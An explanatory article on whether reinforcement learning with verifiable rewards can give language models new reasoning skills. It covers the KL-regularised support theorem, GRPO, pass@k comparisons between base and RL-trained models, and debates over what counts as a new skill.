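# Can reinforcement learning give a language model new reasoning skills if it adds no new token sequences?

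## What does it mean to say that RL cannot create new reasoning?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result with a rule, and updating the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. Since late 2024, AI companies have used RL on a large scale to improve language models at mathematics, programming and other tasks that take many steps of reasoning. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use this kind of training successfully. Researchers agree that the trained models score higher but disagree about why. Some think RL teaches a model new ways to reason, while others think the model already had all these abilities from its earlier training on text and RL only makes good answers more frequent.

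### A language model as a probability distribution

A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Given a text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. A program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

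P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If a model gives each token of a 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.99, it will write exactly that answer about once in 23,000 attempts. Any particular long answer is rare, even from a model that nearly always gets the problem right, because a correct solution can be worded in so many ways. The model's chance of solving the problem is the total probability of all the correct answers.

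RL researchers call a distribution over outputs a policy, and write π(y | x) for the probability of the response y to the prompt x. Training changes the policy by adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters. The base model is the model before the RL run in question. It often comes straight from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, but in some studies it has already had further training.

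### How RL with verifiable rewards works

The RL in question is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which scores answers with an automatic check of correctness. In one of Lambert's examples, the model is asked several times for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A few lines of code extract the final number from each answer and compare it with 77, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, the code runs the model's program against a set of tests. Training then updates the model's parameters to make the answers that passed more likely, and the process repeats, often returning to the same questions hundreds of times. The check usually covers only the result, and the model is not shown how to reach it, so any reasoning that leads to a correct answer must first appear in the model's own samples.

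Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for the update, samples a group of answers to one question. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely, within a limit on how far one step may go. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas. If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Lambert reports that many developers therefore train only on problems that the starting model solves between 20 and 80 per cent of the time.

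Developers can add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, usually the model at the start of the run. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here, the divergence is the average of log π(text) minus log π_ref(text) over texts that the trained model writes, where π_ref is the reference model's policy. The penalty is large when the trained model often writes texts that the reference model would hardly ever write. Lambert notes that many recent reasoning runs omit the penalty, partly because a correctness check is harder to exploit than a learned score and partly to let the model explore further.

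### Imitation and distillation

RL is one of several ways to change a model after pretraining. Another, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate finished responses by raising the probability of each token in them, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. For reasoning tasks, these responses contain the worked steps as well as the answer. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines the loss to minimise as the sum of −log π(token | prompt and earlier tokens) over the response's tokens, averaged over the training examples.

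Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) trains a model on its own answers. The model answers each prompt many times (10 to 30 or more in the successful cases Lambert describes), a filter removes the bad answers, and SFT trains the model on the rest. Because RLVR also trains on the model's own samples, RFT is the natural baseline for testing whether RL adds anything to imitating one's own successes. RFT discards failed answers, while an algorithm such as GRPO trains the model to make them less likely.

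Distillation trains a model on the outputs of another model, normally a stronger one. These outputs can include reasoning that the first model would almost never have produced by itself. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, even the best-known sceptics about RL, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), accept that distillation can give a model something new. They question what a model can learn from its own samples and a score, as it does in RLVR.

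### What repeated attempts measure

A model's average score is a poor guide to what it can do at all, so researchers let it try many times. The measure pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem the arithmetic is short. Let s be the probability that one answer is correct, adding up all the correct answers the model might give. The chance that k independent answers all fail is (1 − s)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

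1 − (1 − s)^k.

Suppose the base model solves a problem with probability s = 0.01 per attempt and the RL-trained model solves it with s = 0.6. With one attempt each, their chances of solving it are 1 per cent and 60 per cent. With 100 attempts, they are 63 per cent and practically 100 per cent. With 500, the base model reaches 99.3 per cent and the difference almost disappears. Both calculations are correct, so whether RL seems to have added a great deal to the model's reach or nothing depends on whether we look at k = 1 or k = 500 attempts.

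The formula also implies that a model will rarely solve a problem in any of its samples if s is far below one over the number of samples. An observed score of zero therefore does not mean that the probability of success is zero, as *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out.

### No new token sequences, or no new skills

The claim that RL cannot create new reasoning often combines two claims, one about token sequences and one about abilities. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, sets out the sceptical argument that RL never introduces token choices from outside the base model's distribution, and therefore cannot widen the range of problems the model can reason its way through. The second claim follows from the first only with a further premise connecting token sequences to abilities.

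The claim that RL cannot create new reasoning can mean that it adds no new token sequences or that it adds no new skills. The first meaning concerns the model's exact support, which is the set of texts to which it gives a probability above zero. This set includes texts with a probability of one in a trillion as well as those the model writes every day. The support theorem, the mathematical argument that sceptics can appeal to, is about this set. The second meaning concerns what the model can reliably do when given a problem.

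A small example shows the difference between the two. Let f reverse a word and g double every letter, so that f("cat") is "tac" and g(f("cat")) is "ttaacc". Suppose a model performs each operation correctly 95 per cent of the time, but when asked for g(f("cat")), it nearly always performs one operation and stops. It tries to apply g to the result of f only once in 10,000 attempts. Ignoring lucky guesses, its chance of a correct answer is 0.0001 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about one in 11,000.

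Suppose that training raises the rate at which the model starts with the right plan from one in 10,000 to nine in ten, and changes nothing else. The chance of a correct answer is now 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 81 per cent. The base model could already write "tac" and then "ttaacc", and very rarely did, so training added no new token sequences. It is much less clear that training added no new skills. Even 1,000 attempts with the base model would have had only about a 9 per cent chance of producing a correct answer, so a person who needed one could not have got it in an ordinary session. With 50,000 attempts, the chance is 99 per cent. If the trained model also chains operations that never appeared together in its training, it has learned something more general than a preference for certain texts.

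*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a more complex version of this example to test whether RL can teach a model to combine operations it already knows. The same situation arises in ordinary language. For example, *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) includes a question about the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. A model may know each of these relations without ever having seen an example that links one to the next.

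A model can also learn to write new text without gaining a new skill. For example, if training teaches it to draw a box around every final answer, its output will be full of sequences that the base model hardly ever wrote, but it may be no better at mathematics than before.

The answer depends partly on what "skill" means. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) defines skills as the reusable basic operations that a task requires, and treats composition, the use of several together, as something a model does with its skills. By that definition, the model in the example had both of its skills all along. Yuan and colleagues call a single operation such as f an atomic skill, and they count a new way of combining atomic skills as a new skill if it lets the model solve problems it previously could not. Two people could therefore agree on every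 measurement of the f-and-g model and still disagree about whether it gained a new skill. Yuan and colleagues' definition seems closer to ordinary speech, in which someone who can add and multiply but cannot work out a shopping bill still has something to learn.

### The two camps

Doubts about how much RL adds predate the current reasoning models. *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (Havrilla, Du and colleagues, 2024) compared several RL methods and concluded that the models did not explore much beyond the solutions their fine-tuned starting points already produced. In the same experiments, though, RL raised the share of problems solved at least once in 96 attempts.

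Yue and colleagues made the best-known sceptical case. Their main evidence is based on pass@k, which measures whether a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. RL-trained models do better when k is small, but base models catch up and overtake them when k is large. Sceptics also point to work, cited in the theory survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), in which weak or even random rewards improved a model's mathematics. This is hard to explain if the model was learning its mathematics from the reward. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) also notes in its review of earlier work that base models already have habits that look like products of RL, such as going back over a failed step or checking a result.

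The opposing camp cites results on problems that the base model fails even with many attempts. Yuan and colleagues report that on such problems, the RL-trained model's lead over the base model grows with the number of attempts. They suspect that the sceptics tested mainly on tasks that base models could already do, where there was little need for RL to teach anything. *Beyond the Black Box* also describes work by other researchers, who found that long training runs with periodic resets led models to strategies absent from the base model.

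When Yue and colleagues or Yuan and colleagues call a problem beyond the base model, they mean that the model can't solve it within some practical number of tries. Neither side argues that the base model gives every correct solution zero probability. Yue and colleagues grant that even tokens drawn at random would hit on a correct solution given an astronomically large number of samples, and Yuan and colleagues grant that any reasonable model would solve every problem with unlimited attempts.

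Lambert has long described training after pretraining as elicitation, meaning that it draws out what the base model already contains. He compares the base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car, which a team receives at the start of the season and improves the car around during the year. But he expects the elicitation description to hold only when the later training uses little computing power. DeepSeek used about 147,000 hours of processor time on the RL for R1, roughly 5 per cent of what it had used to pretrain the underlying model, and developers have since put far more computing power into RL. If RL can only select among abilities that pretraining supplied, the gains from that extra computing power are limited.

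## What does the support theorem prove about a language model?

Many RL runs try to maximise the average reward minus a KL penalty. The support theorem shows that, for a single prompt, the policy that scores highest on this objective gives zero probability to every answer that has zero probability under the reference model, so it adds nothing to the reference model's exact support. The theorem is sound, but it can limit reasoning only by excluding those answers, and a language model gives almost no answers zero probability.

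### The best policy for a single prompt

Fix a prompt. Let π_ref(y) be the probability of the answer y under the reference model, r(y) its reward, and β the KL coefficient, a number that sets the weight of the penalty. The task is to find the policy π with the largest value of

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

where each sum runs over all possible answers and log is the natural logarithm. The first sum is the average reward and the second is the KL divergence from the reference model. Write b for 1/β, so that a large b means a weak penalty. Dividing the objective by β does not change which policy is best, and the two sums then combine into one:

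−Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) e^(b r(y))) ).

Apart from the minus sign, this looks like a KL divergence between π and the quantities π_ref(y) e^(b r(y)), except that those quantities do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(b r(y)) / Z.

The objective is now log Z minus the KL divergence of π from π*. Z does not depend on π, so maximizing the objective means minimizing the divergence. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

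If π_ref(y) is zero, then π*(y) is zero too, however large the reward. A policy that gave y any probability would have an infinite KL divergence from the reference model, and so an infinite penalty.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives the result this way. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it using calculus and describes the optimum as the base policy, exponentially tilted by the reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which language-model researchers largely rediscovered. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as a prior belief about what to write, the reward as evidence, and π* as the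 updated belief.

### What happens to rare correct answers

In RLVR the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The factor e^(b r(y)) is then e^b for every correct answer and 1 for every wrong one. Let c be the reference model's total probability of answering correctly. The sum Z is 1 − c + e^b c, and the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, e^b / Z. Their total probability becomes

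e^b c / (1 − c + e^b c).

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of correct to wrong answers. The odds start at c / (1 − c), and the optimum multiplies them by e^b.

Suppose that c is one in a million. With b = 10, e^b is about 22,000 and the chance of a correct answer rises to 2.2 per cent. With b = 20, e^b is about 485 million and the chance rises to 99.8 per cent. Weakening the penalty takes the policy from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding, without adding any sequences to the exact support.

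The large difference between b = 10 and b = 20 comes from the KL penalty for full success. A policy that always answers correctly and keeps the correct answers in their old proportions gives each of them 1/c times its old probability, so its KL divergence from the reference model is log(1/c). Wu and colleagues prove that no fully correct policy has a smaller divergence. For c = one in a million, the divergence is 13.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A reward of 1 is worth b nats on the same scale, so the reward for full success is smaller than the KL penalty at b = 10 but larger at b = 20.

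In a long answer, 13.8 nats is a small change per token. Over 10,000 tokens, it averages about 0.0014 nats per token. A policy can therefore go from almost never solving a problem to always solving it while its next-token probabilities stay, on average, very close to the reference model's. This makes a small KL divergence from the base model weak evidence that training hasn't changed the model's abilities.

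As b grows without limit, the probability of a wrong answer falls to zero and π* approaches the reference model's own distribution over correct answers. Dymetman calls this the filtered model, because sampling from the reference model and discarding the wrong answers gives the same distribution. The sceptics' view is appealing largely because the ideal result of RL is the base model plus a filter. But at c = one in a million, filtering takes a million samples on average to produce each correct answer, while the trained model takes one.

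Under the formula, ideal reweighting also cannot lower pass@k for any k. Wu and colleagues point out that the factor e^b / Z is never below 1 for a correct answer, so no correct answer becomes less likely. An early version of their paper argued that the same reweighting could lower pass@k at large k by making rare correct answers less likely, but the current version proves the opposite. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both found that trained models fail some problems their base models could solve, so the cause must be something that real training does differently from ideal reweighting.

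The early version also claimed, wrongly, that reweighting always reduces entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The claim relied on an identity that holds when the reference distribution is uniform but not in general. The current version gives a counterexample with two answers. If the reference model answers wrongly with probability 0.9 and correctly with probability 0.1, multiplying the odds of the correct answer by 9 makes both probabilities 0.5, and the entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.693 nats. If both start at 0.5, the same factor raises the probability of the correct answer to 0.9, and the entropy falls back to 0.325. Moving probability towards correct answers can therefore spread the distribution out when those answers are rare, although people often use "sharpening" to mean that training concentrates a distribution.

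### Do real training algorithms follow the formula?

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, the strength of its updates depends on how often the model succeeds. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out the ideal GRPO update for right-or-wrong rewards, leaving out the limit on step size. The result is again the reference model multiplied by an exponential, and the effective value of b is

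1 / (β √(p(1 − p))),

where p is the current policy's success rate. (A small constant under the root prevents division by zero.) At p = 0.5 this equals 2/β, and at p = 0.01 it is about 10/β, so the ideal update favours correct answers more strongly when they are rare. Mroueh also shows that repeated updates settle, under mild conditions, at a success rate above the reference model's, as long as the reference model's rate was not zero.

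Some recipes leave out the KL penalty, so the exponential formula doesn't apply to them. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, found that without the penalty, several algorithms each maximise, for each prompt, some increasing function of the total probability of a correct answer. REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, maximises that probability itself. Rejection sampling maximises something close to its logarithm, and GRPO something close to the arcsine of its square root. If the model is flexible enough, all of these functions reach their maximum when the model puts all the probability on correct answers.

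Without the penalty, however, nothing determines how the policy should divide its probability among the correct answers. Dymetman notes that a policy that always writes the same correct answer then scores as well as one that keeps all the variety of the base model. The penalty gives the more varied policy the higher score.

### Why exact support excludes almost nothing

A language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The probability of a token is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over the whole vocabulary. Because e raised to any finite number is positive, every token has a positive probability at every step. The probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every sequence within the model's length limit has a positive probability and is therefore in the exact support.

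Real sampling programs often truncate the distribution. In their entropy measurements, for example, Wu and colleagues used a rule that keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95 per cent and discards the rest. The sampling program gives the discarded tokens a probability of exactly zero, but which tokens it discards depends on the model's current scores. Training can raise a discarded token's score enough for the rule to keep it, so the support of a truncated sampler can grow during training.

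An untrained network with random parameters also ends in a softmax, so it has the same exact support as the best current model. The same is true of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, up to the length of text it can handle. Wu and colleagues think RL is unlikely to unlock advanced reasoning in GPT-2. They are probably right, but exact support cannot be the reason, because GPT-2 gives every short proof a positive probability. Exact support doesn't distinguish GPT-2's abilities from a current model's, so we can't use it to determine what RL adds to either.

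Davis and Recht observe that the algorithms they analyze cannot make progress if neither the base model nor the engineer can generate a correct answer. In practice, this covers problems on which no sample ever succeeds. It does not apply to a problem that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes their work as a formal proof that the base model's latent capability limits RLVR. That conclusion is stronger than their analysis supports, since their equations have no term for "latent capability".

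In the early version of their paper, Wu and colleagues also inferred from the support theorem that the trained model's pass@k cannot exceed the base model's as k goes to infinity. With a softmax, both models have a positive chance of solving any problem with a correct answer short enough to write. Both limits therefore equal 1, so the inequality is true but does not distinguish the two models.

### What can replace exact support

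An argument about the limits of RL needs a narrower definition of what a model can do. The most obvious one, which counts only sequences with a probability above some small threshold, fails for long answers.

Wu and colleagues measured a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained by distillation and that served as the base model for a later RL run. Over five mathematics benchmarks, its answers averaged 10,422 tokens, and its next-token distributions had an average entropy of 0.44 nats. Entropy is the average of −log(probability) for a token drawn from the distribution, so a typical answer has a −log(probability) of about 0.44 × 10,422, or 4,600 nats, which corresponds to a probability near 10^−1990. That is far below any threshold based on a feasible number of samples. Multiplying two averages gives only a rough figure, but the conclusion would hold even if the exponent were off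 by several hundred.

The model solves 85 per cent of the problems in MATH500, one of the five benchmarks, on a single attempt. The same estimate gives its typical answer there a probability of about 10^−1040. If support were defined by a threshold on the probability of single sequences, even the answers to problems that the model nearly always solves would lie outside its support.

The probability of a typical sequence also does not track ability. After RL, the model is more reliable and solves 92 per cent of MATH500, but its typical answer has a probability near 10^−1190, about 150 orders of magnitude lower than the base model's typical answer had. The probability fell even though the answers became somewhat shorter, because the entropy per token rose. It is this low mostly because a solution can be worded in so many ways.

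Another fix is to count problems instead of individual answers. A problem is accessible if the model's total probability of solving it, over all correct answers, is above a stated threshold. Wu and colleagues moved towards this definition over successive versions of their paper. The early version's theorem concerned every correct answer with probability above zero, and its appendix also estimated a cutoff ε, an upper limit on the probability of a single correct answer that fails to appear in k samples. A version from February 2026 still applied the cutoff to single completions, though it treated all reasoning that led to the same verified result as one item. Wu and colleagues now count a question as accessible when the total probability of a correct answer exceeds ε, so the wording of an answer no longer affects the count.

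Under this definition, the ideal reweighting can make new problems accessible without adding any sequence to the exact support, which runs against the usual use of the support theorem. Wu and colleagues prove that the accessible set can only grow, at every threshold, if the reweighting acts on each question separately. For example, a problem with c = one in a million is inaccessible at a threshold of one in a thousand. Reweighting with b = 10 raises its success probability to 2.2 per cent, which makes it accessible, so the model can now solve it in practice.

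The measure pass@k applies the same idea to a fixed number of attempts, k. If every attempt fails, the result only sets an upper limit on the success probability. For 8,192 independent samples that all fail, Wu and colleagues calculate a 95 per cent upper confidence limit of 0.00037, or about one in 2,700. The true probability could be one in 5,000 or one in a trillion, and an RL run that draws millions of samples would probably find a success in the first case but not in the second.

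Accessible problems and pass@k are both defined over complete answers, but a model can cover the parts of a solution without covering the whole. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work by Foster and colleagues, who showed that in many cases RL methods need the base model to have good coverage of the desired behaviour. The model in this example meets that condition if we measure coverage over steps, but not if we measure it over complete answers.

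Sceptics argue that RL never introduces token choices from outside the base model's distribution. This is trivially true of exact support, since the base model gives every token some probability. If the claim is only about plausible tokens, it describes a real restriction, but two plausible tokens at each of 1,000 positions still allow about 10^301 different texts. Whether the model solves a problem can depend on which of those texts it usually writes.

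Finally, we can ask which procedures a model can carry out. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RLVR makes the small sub-tasks of a problem more reliable and so constructs complex reasoning paths that were absent from the base model. "Absent" here has to mean something like "followed only by rare accident when the base model is given the problem", because the path cannot have had zero probability. In the example from the previous section, the base model could reverse a word and could double its letters, but it set out to do one after the other only once in 10,000 attempts. Measured by steps, it had nearly everything it needed, but the task was not among its accessible problems at a threshold of one in a thousand. Whether it had the procedure is harder to say, because a procedure is a way of producing answers, not a set of answers.

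### The network and the algorithm it has learned

In an online discussion of Yue and colleagues' results, one participant tried to avoid the problem with exact support by stating the sceptical view in terms of procedures. The argument distinguishes a neural network from the algorithm it has learned. A network trained as a calculator has some tiny probability of completing "2 + 2 =" with "duck", because it ends in a softmax. But the algorithm it has learned would never produce "duck". On this view, if the sampler draws that token, the output is noise and the network isn't calculating at that moment.

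The participant extended this to large language models. Suppose someone obtained the solution to a famous open problem from the distant future and forced today's model to write it out token by token. The model gives the text a positive probability, but the computation inside the network would not be a train of thought leading to the solution. It would resemble the calculator's "duck" repeated thousands of times. So as k increases in a pass@k test, the successes at some point stop being unusual products of the learned algorithm and become accidents that any random network might have produced.

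On this account, pretraining creates the algorithm, and RL makes small adjustments within it. RL can then select only among the outputs that the algorithm can produce, a set far smaller than the exact support, which contains every output the softmax permits. This version of "RL cannot create new reasoning" would therefore be a substantive claim.

Another participant replied that the pass@k results do not show this. A base model may do better at large k just because its answers are more varied, regardless of how RL changes the underlying algorithm. The participant also pointed out that RL runs in rounds. Each round strengthens the computations that led to rewarded answers, and the next round samples from the changed model. After many rounds, the model may use computations that the original algorithm was very unlikely to produce, even though each round built on something the current model had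 done.

The argument seems right that a list of possible outputs is a poor description of what a model can do. But it needs a way to distinguish a rare product of the learned algorithm from an accident, and low probability alone is not enough. The model in our example rarely follows the plan of reversing "cat" and then doubling the letters, but when it does, it carries out each operation with 95 per cent reliability, far better than random tokens would. A model that gets 20 steps right once in a million attempts may be using its ordinary abilities at every step. The claim that RL only adjusts an existing algorithm is a hypothesis about what happens inside networks, and the support theorem neither implies it nor depends on it.

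### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that training can set each answer's probability independently, one prompt at a time, but a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt and every answer. Mroueh states that moving from parameters to probabilities assumes the network can represent any policy. Davis and Recht find it hard to predict what their objectives do in practice when the training set contains more than one question.

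Shared parameters can produce gains that the theorem does not describe. Suppose RL rewards our example model for reversing "cat" and then doubling each letter. The update makes the model more likely to plan both operations, and the model uses some of the same parameters for other words. It may then succeed with "dog", for which it never received a reward. The theorem doesn't cover prompts outside the training set, because the objective has no term for them, but new problems are where we would look for a new skill. Because parameters are shared, an update that helps on one question may also make success on another less likely.

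In the early version of Wu and colleagues' paper, the proof of the support theorem follows the training steps instead of solving for the optimum. According to the proof, an answer with zero probability is never sampled, so it contributes nothing to the update and its probability stays at zero. The last step holds if each answer has its own parameter. In a network, updates from other answers also change the parameters that produce this one, so its probability can change even if it is never sampled. A softmax model never assigns a probability of exactly zero, but the same reasoning applies to answers that are too rare to be sampled.

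If a network cannot represent the ideal policy, training may also lead it to a much narrower one. Dymetman gives an example with five possible answers, three of them correct. The filtered model gives the correct answers 20, 44 and 36 per cent of the time. One candidate policy stays close to these proportions but answers wrongly 7 per cent of the time. Another gives a single correct answer 88 per cent of the time and is wrong only 2 per cent of the time. If the network can represent only these two policies, the narrow one scores higher on the objective once b exceeds about 16, because the gain in correctness then outweighs the loss of variety. So as the penalty weakens, a limited network can move away from the filtered model, even though the ideal policy approaches it. This is one way real training could lose correct solutions that the base model produced.

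The formula also assumes that training takes account of every possible answer. In π*, the probability of every correct answer rises by the same factor, whether or not that answer has ever been sampled. Real training computes its updates from a limited number of samples, so it directly reinforces only the correct answers that appear in them. For a problem where c is one in a million, about one in 125,000 groups of eight samples contains a success. How a run could find such successes is a separate question from what it would do with them.

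Some recipes also change the reference model during training. Wu and colleagues tested models trained with ProRL, a method for long RL runs that periodically resets the reference. In the ideal calculation, each reset allows the policy to move further. Starting from c = one in a million, a run with b = 10 reaches a success rate of 2.2 per cent. If that policy becomes the new reference and training repeats with b = 10, the two factors of e^10 multiply to e^20 and the success rate reaches 99.8 per cent. Full success requires a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the original model, but only 3.8 nats from the new reference. With enough resets, even a strong penalty does not keep the policy close to the original base model. Only answers with exactly zero probability would stay out of reach at every stage, and a softmax gives every answer a probability above zero.

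## What do repeated-sampling tests show about the limits of RL?

In most published tests, an RL-trained model solves more problems than its base model on the first attempt, but fewer when both get hundreds or thousands of attempts. RL-trained models solve some problems that their base models never solved, but they usually fail on a larger number that their base models did solve. The tests are good evidence that common training recipes narrow the range of problems a model can solve. They are weaker evidence about skills, because they measure how many problems a model solves, not how it solves them.

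### The crossing curves

Yue and colleagues compared base models with RL-trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Their main mathematics tests used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta. The RL versions came from SimpleRLZoo, a public project that trained them with GRPO on school and competition problems and rewarded only correct answers. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to the 2024 AIME, a 30-question American competition for strong secondary-school students.

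Both models received the same prompt, without the worked examples that researchers often give to base models, and each answer could run to 16,384 tokens. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is, was 0.6, a setting that favours likely tokens. Yue and colleagues drew 128 samples per problem on some benchmarks and 1,024 on others, including AIME. If c of the n samples are correct, their estimate of pass@k is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n include a correct one:

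1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level problems in mathematics and science, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. Two other RL models with strong AIME results, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, led by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but fell behind at higher k. The programming and image tests showed the same pattern, although most of the starting models in those tests had already been fine-tuned.

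In a separate run, Yue and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, using GRPO for 450 steps. On the training problems, pass@1 rose from 9.9 to 42.5 per cent but pass@256 fell from 67.2 to 64.3 per cent, so the model solved fewer of the problems it had trained on when given 256 attempts at each. On similar problems outside the training set, pass@1 rose from 10.2 to 28.3 per cent and pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 63.9 per cent.

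The base model overtakes the trained models less consistently than the paper's summary suggests. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, Reinforce++ beat the base model by 0.5 or 0.6 points at k = 256 on all three problem sets. The GRPO model was also a point ahead on MATH500 after 150 steps, and fell behind the base model only with further training. The base model may still overtake these models beyond 256 attempts, but at 256 some of the trained models solved at least as many problems overall.

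Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On about 50 consecutive programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

Distillation gave a different result from RL. DeepSeek had fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on reasoning written by its much larger R1. The distilled model's pass@k stayed well above the base model's at every k tested, while that of an RL-trained version of the same base model did not. The test can therefore detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve.

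### Lucky guesses

Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64 per cent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts at a problem. A base model that could narrow the range a little would have a better chance, even without solving the problem.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They asked the base model to answer the AIME questions without any reasoning and removed those it occasionally got right. The curves still crossed on the remaining 18 of the 30 questions. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solved problems, those with a success rate under 5 per cent. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of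 6. Guessing is much less of a concern in programming because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

Judging reasoning by hand is hard. One of the two base-model solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct is about how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The method and final answer, 73, are right, but the model makes two addition errors that cancel. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. Whether this counts as a sound solution or a lucky one depends on how strict the reader is.

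Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used a stricter measure called CoT-Pass@K. An attempt succeeds only if the answer is correct and the chain of thought, the written reasoning before it, is accurate and complete. When they compared DAPO-32B with its base model, the base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as before. But on CoT-Pass@K, DAPO-32B kept a clear lead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 exam is the better evidence because it came out after the base model's training data ended.

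The trained model's lead did not appear on every benchmark. On two easier ones, the base model soon found sound solutions too, and on Minerva the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because Minerva includes many physics problems and free-form answers, while DAPO-32B trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

The result also depends on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from a version of R1. It read each solution several times, and Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand. When many answers are right by luck, the judge will sometimes pass a bad solution, which helps the base model. It may also reject short solutions that skip steps, which would hurt the base model, whose solutions average about 1,400 tokens against 5,000 for DAPO-32B, by Wu and colleagues' count. The strict measure does show that ordinary pass@k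 exaggerates what base models can do on some exams, but one pair of models and 30 questions per exam are too few to show how common that is.

Wen and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why rewarding correct answers should improve reasoning. Let p be the share of samples with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning ends in a correct answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. With large groups of samples, GRPO's average score is (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for a sound solution and −p(α − β)/σ for an unsound one, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, training favours sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the final answer. The argument covers only the training problems. It is also compatible with the sceptics' view, because the sound reasoning that GRPO favours comes from the model's own samples.

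### Does low perplexity show that the reasoning was already there?

Two models can solve the same problem in different ways, so Yue and colleagues looked for more direct evidence that the trained model's reasoning came from the base model. They used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is under a model's probabilities. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log(probability) over the text's tokens. If every token had a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2.

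For two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues sampled 16 answers from the base model and 16 from its RL-trained version, then computed each answer's perplexity under the base model. The trained model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the base model's range. The researchers conclude that the base model was already very likely to write such answers.

That conclusion doesn't follow from an average over tokens. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens contains one decisive step that the base model would take only once in a million tries, while the other 999 tokens average 0.1 nats each. The decisive step raises the perplexity only from 1.11 to 1.12. Repetitive text lowers the average further, because a model that often restates the question or copies out earlier equations produces many tokens that are easy to predict, whatever it does in between.

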